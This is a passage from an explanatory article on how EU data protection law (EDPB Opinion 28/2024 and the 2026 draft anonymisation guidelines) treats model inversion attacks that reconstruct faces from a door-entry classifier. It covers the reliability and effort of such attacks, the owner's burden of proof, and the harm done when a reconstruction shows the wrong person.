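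In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) had already rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant for every person concerned. An internal model that only employees can access may need less testing than one anybody can download.

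That test applies to models that aren't designed to provide personal data about the people they learned from. Models that are designed to do so can't be anonymous, and the opinion gives the example of one trained to mimic a particular person's voice. A door-entry classifier is a borderline case, because it doesn't generate images of Ines but its purpose is to identify her from a photograph. Arguably, it isn't anonymous for that reason alone, even without any reconstruction.

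The rules may still change. The draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The European Commission also proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

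### What would count as evidence of extraction

The draft guidelines contain a test for whether an inference about someone relies on that person's data. An assessor can produce the data under examination twice, once with the person's records and once without, and see whether the inference works only in the first case. If it works equally well in both, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Retraining the door-entry model with a stand-in for Ines is essentially the same experiment. Veale and colleagues include a similar comparison in their account of inversion, in which data recovered about people in the training set are more accurate than guesses about people outside it.

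An attacker must also be able to rely on the result to some extent. The EDPB describes someone who infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. That doesn't count as effective identification. The thief with 84 good faces among 300 is in a better position, but still has only a 28% chance of being right about any one of them. The draft sets no minimum level of reliability. A 28% chance might be enough for a fraudster sending out fake messages, but it shouldn't be enough for an employer deciding whom to dismiss.

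The standard in Opinion 28/2024 applies to every person in the training set, so a firm can't rely on a low average success rate across all 300 employees if the attack reliably exposes one man with an unusual scar. Testing each person once isn't enough to rule out such a case. Even if all 300 attempts failed, the average chance of success could still be as high as 1% per attempt (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and it could be much higher for a few individuals.

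The effort an attack takes also matters, and the technical results on this point support a finding of risk. *DiffMI* needs 98 to 256 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, once its reusable pool of starting points is ready. That is hardly a disproportionate effort, although the attacker must first obtain an embedding. For classifiers, the comparable obstacle is obtaining the weights.

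The opinion treats a defence's success in tests against well-known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only, which agrees with what happened when researchers adapted their attacks to the defences. The model's owner still bears the burden of showing that the model is anonymous, because an authority that can't confirm the claim may find that the owner has failed to meet its obligations. Ines would struggle to prove a leak. Veale and colleagues point out that a suitable second dataset might exist on an illicit market where neither she nor the regulator could get it, so the risk would be hard to assess even with full access to the model.

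### When the picture leads to someone else

Suppose the search for class 147 turns up Marta, who has no connection to the firm. The thief concludes that she works there and starts sending her threats. The threats harm Marta, but the classifier hasn't leaked anything about her, and her case is no evidence that it leaked anything about Ines.

Data protection law allows for both points. The EDPB accepts in its opinion that personal data inferred from a model may be inaccurate, so the false claim that Marta works at the firm can still be personal data about her. But the draft guidelines distinguish such a claim from the data used to produce it. If a bank uses an anonymised set of old loans to predict that a new applicant won't repay, the prediction is about the applicant, who was never in the set, but it doesn't turn the old loans into the applicant's data.

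A reconstructed image can cause harm even if the attack did not recover the person's appearance. If the class is labelled with Ines's name but the attack produces a stranger's face, anyone who publishes the picture as "Ines" spreads false information about her and may also cause trouble for someone who resembles the picture.

A defence can make this kind of mistake more likely. If it leads the attack to a sharp, believable portrait of the wrong woman, it hides what Ines looks like but gives the thief good reason to accuse someone else.
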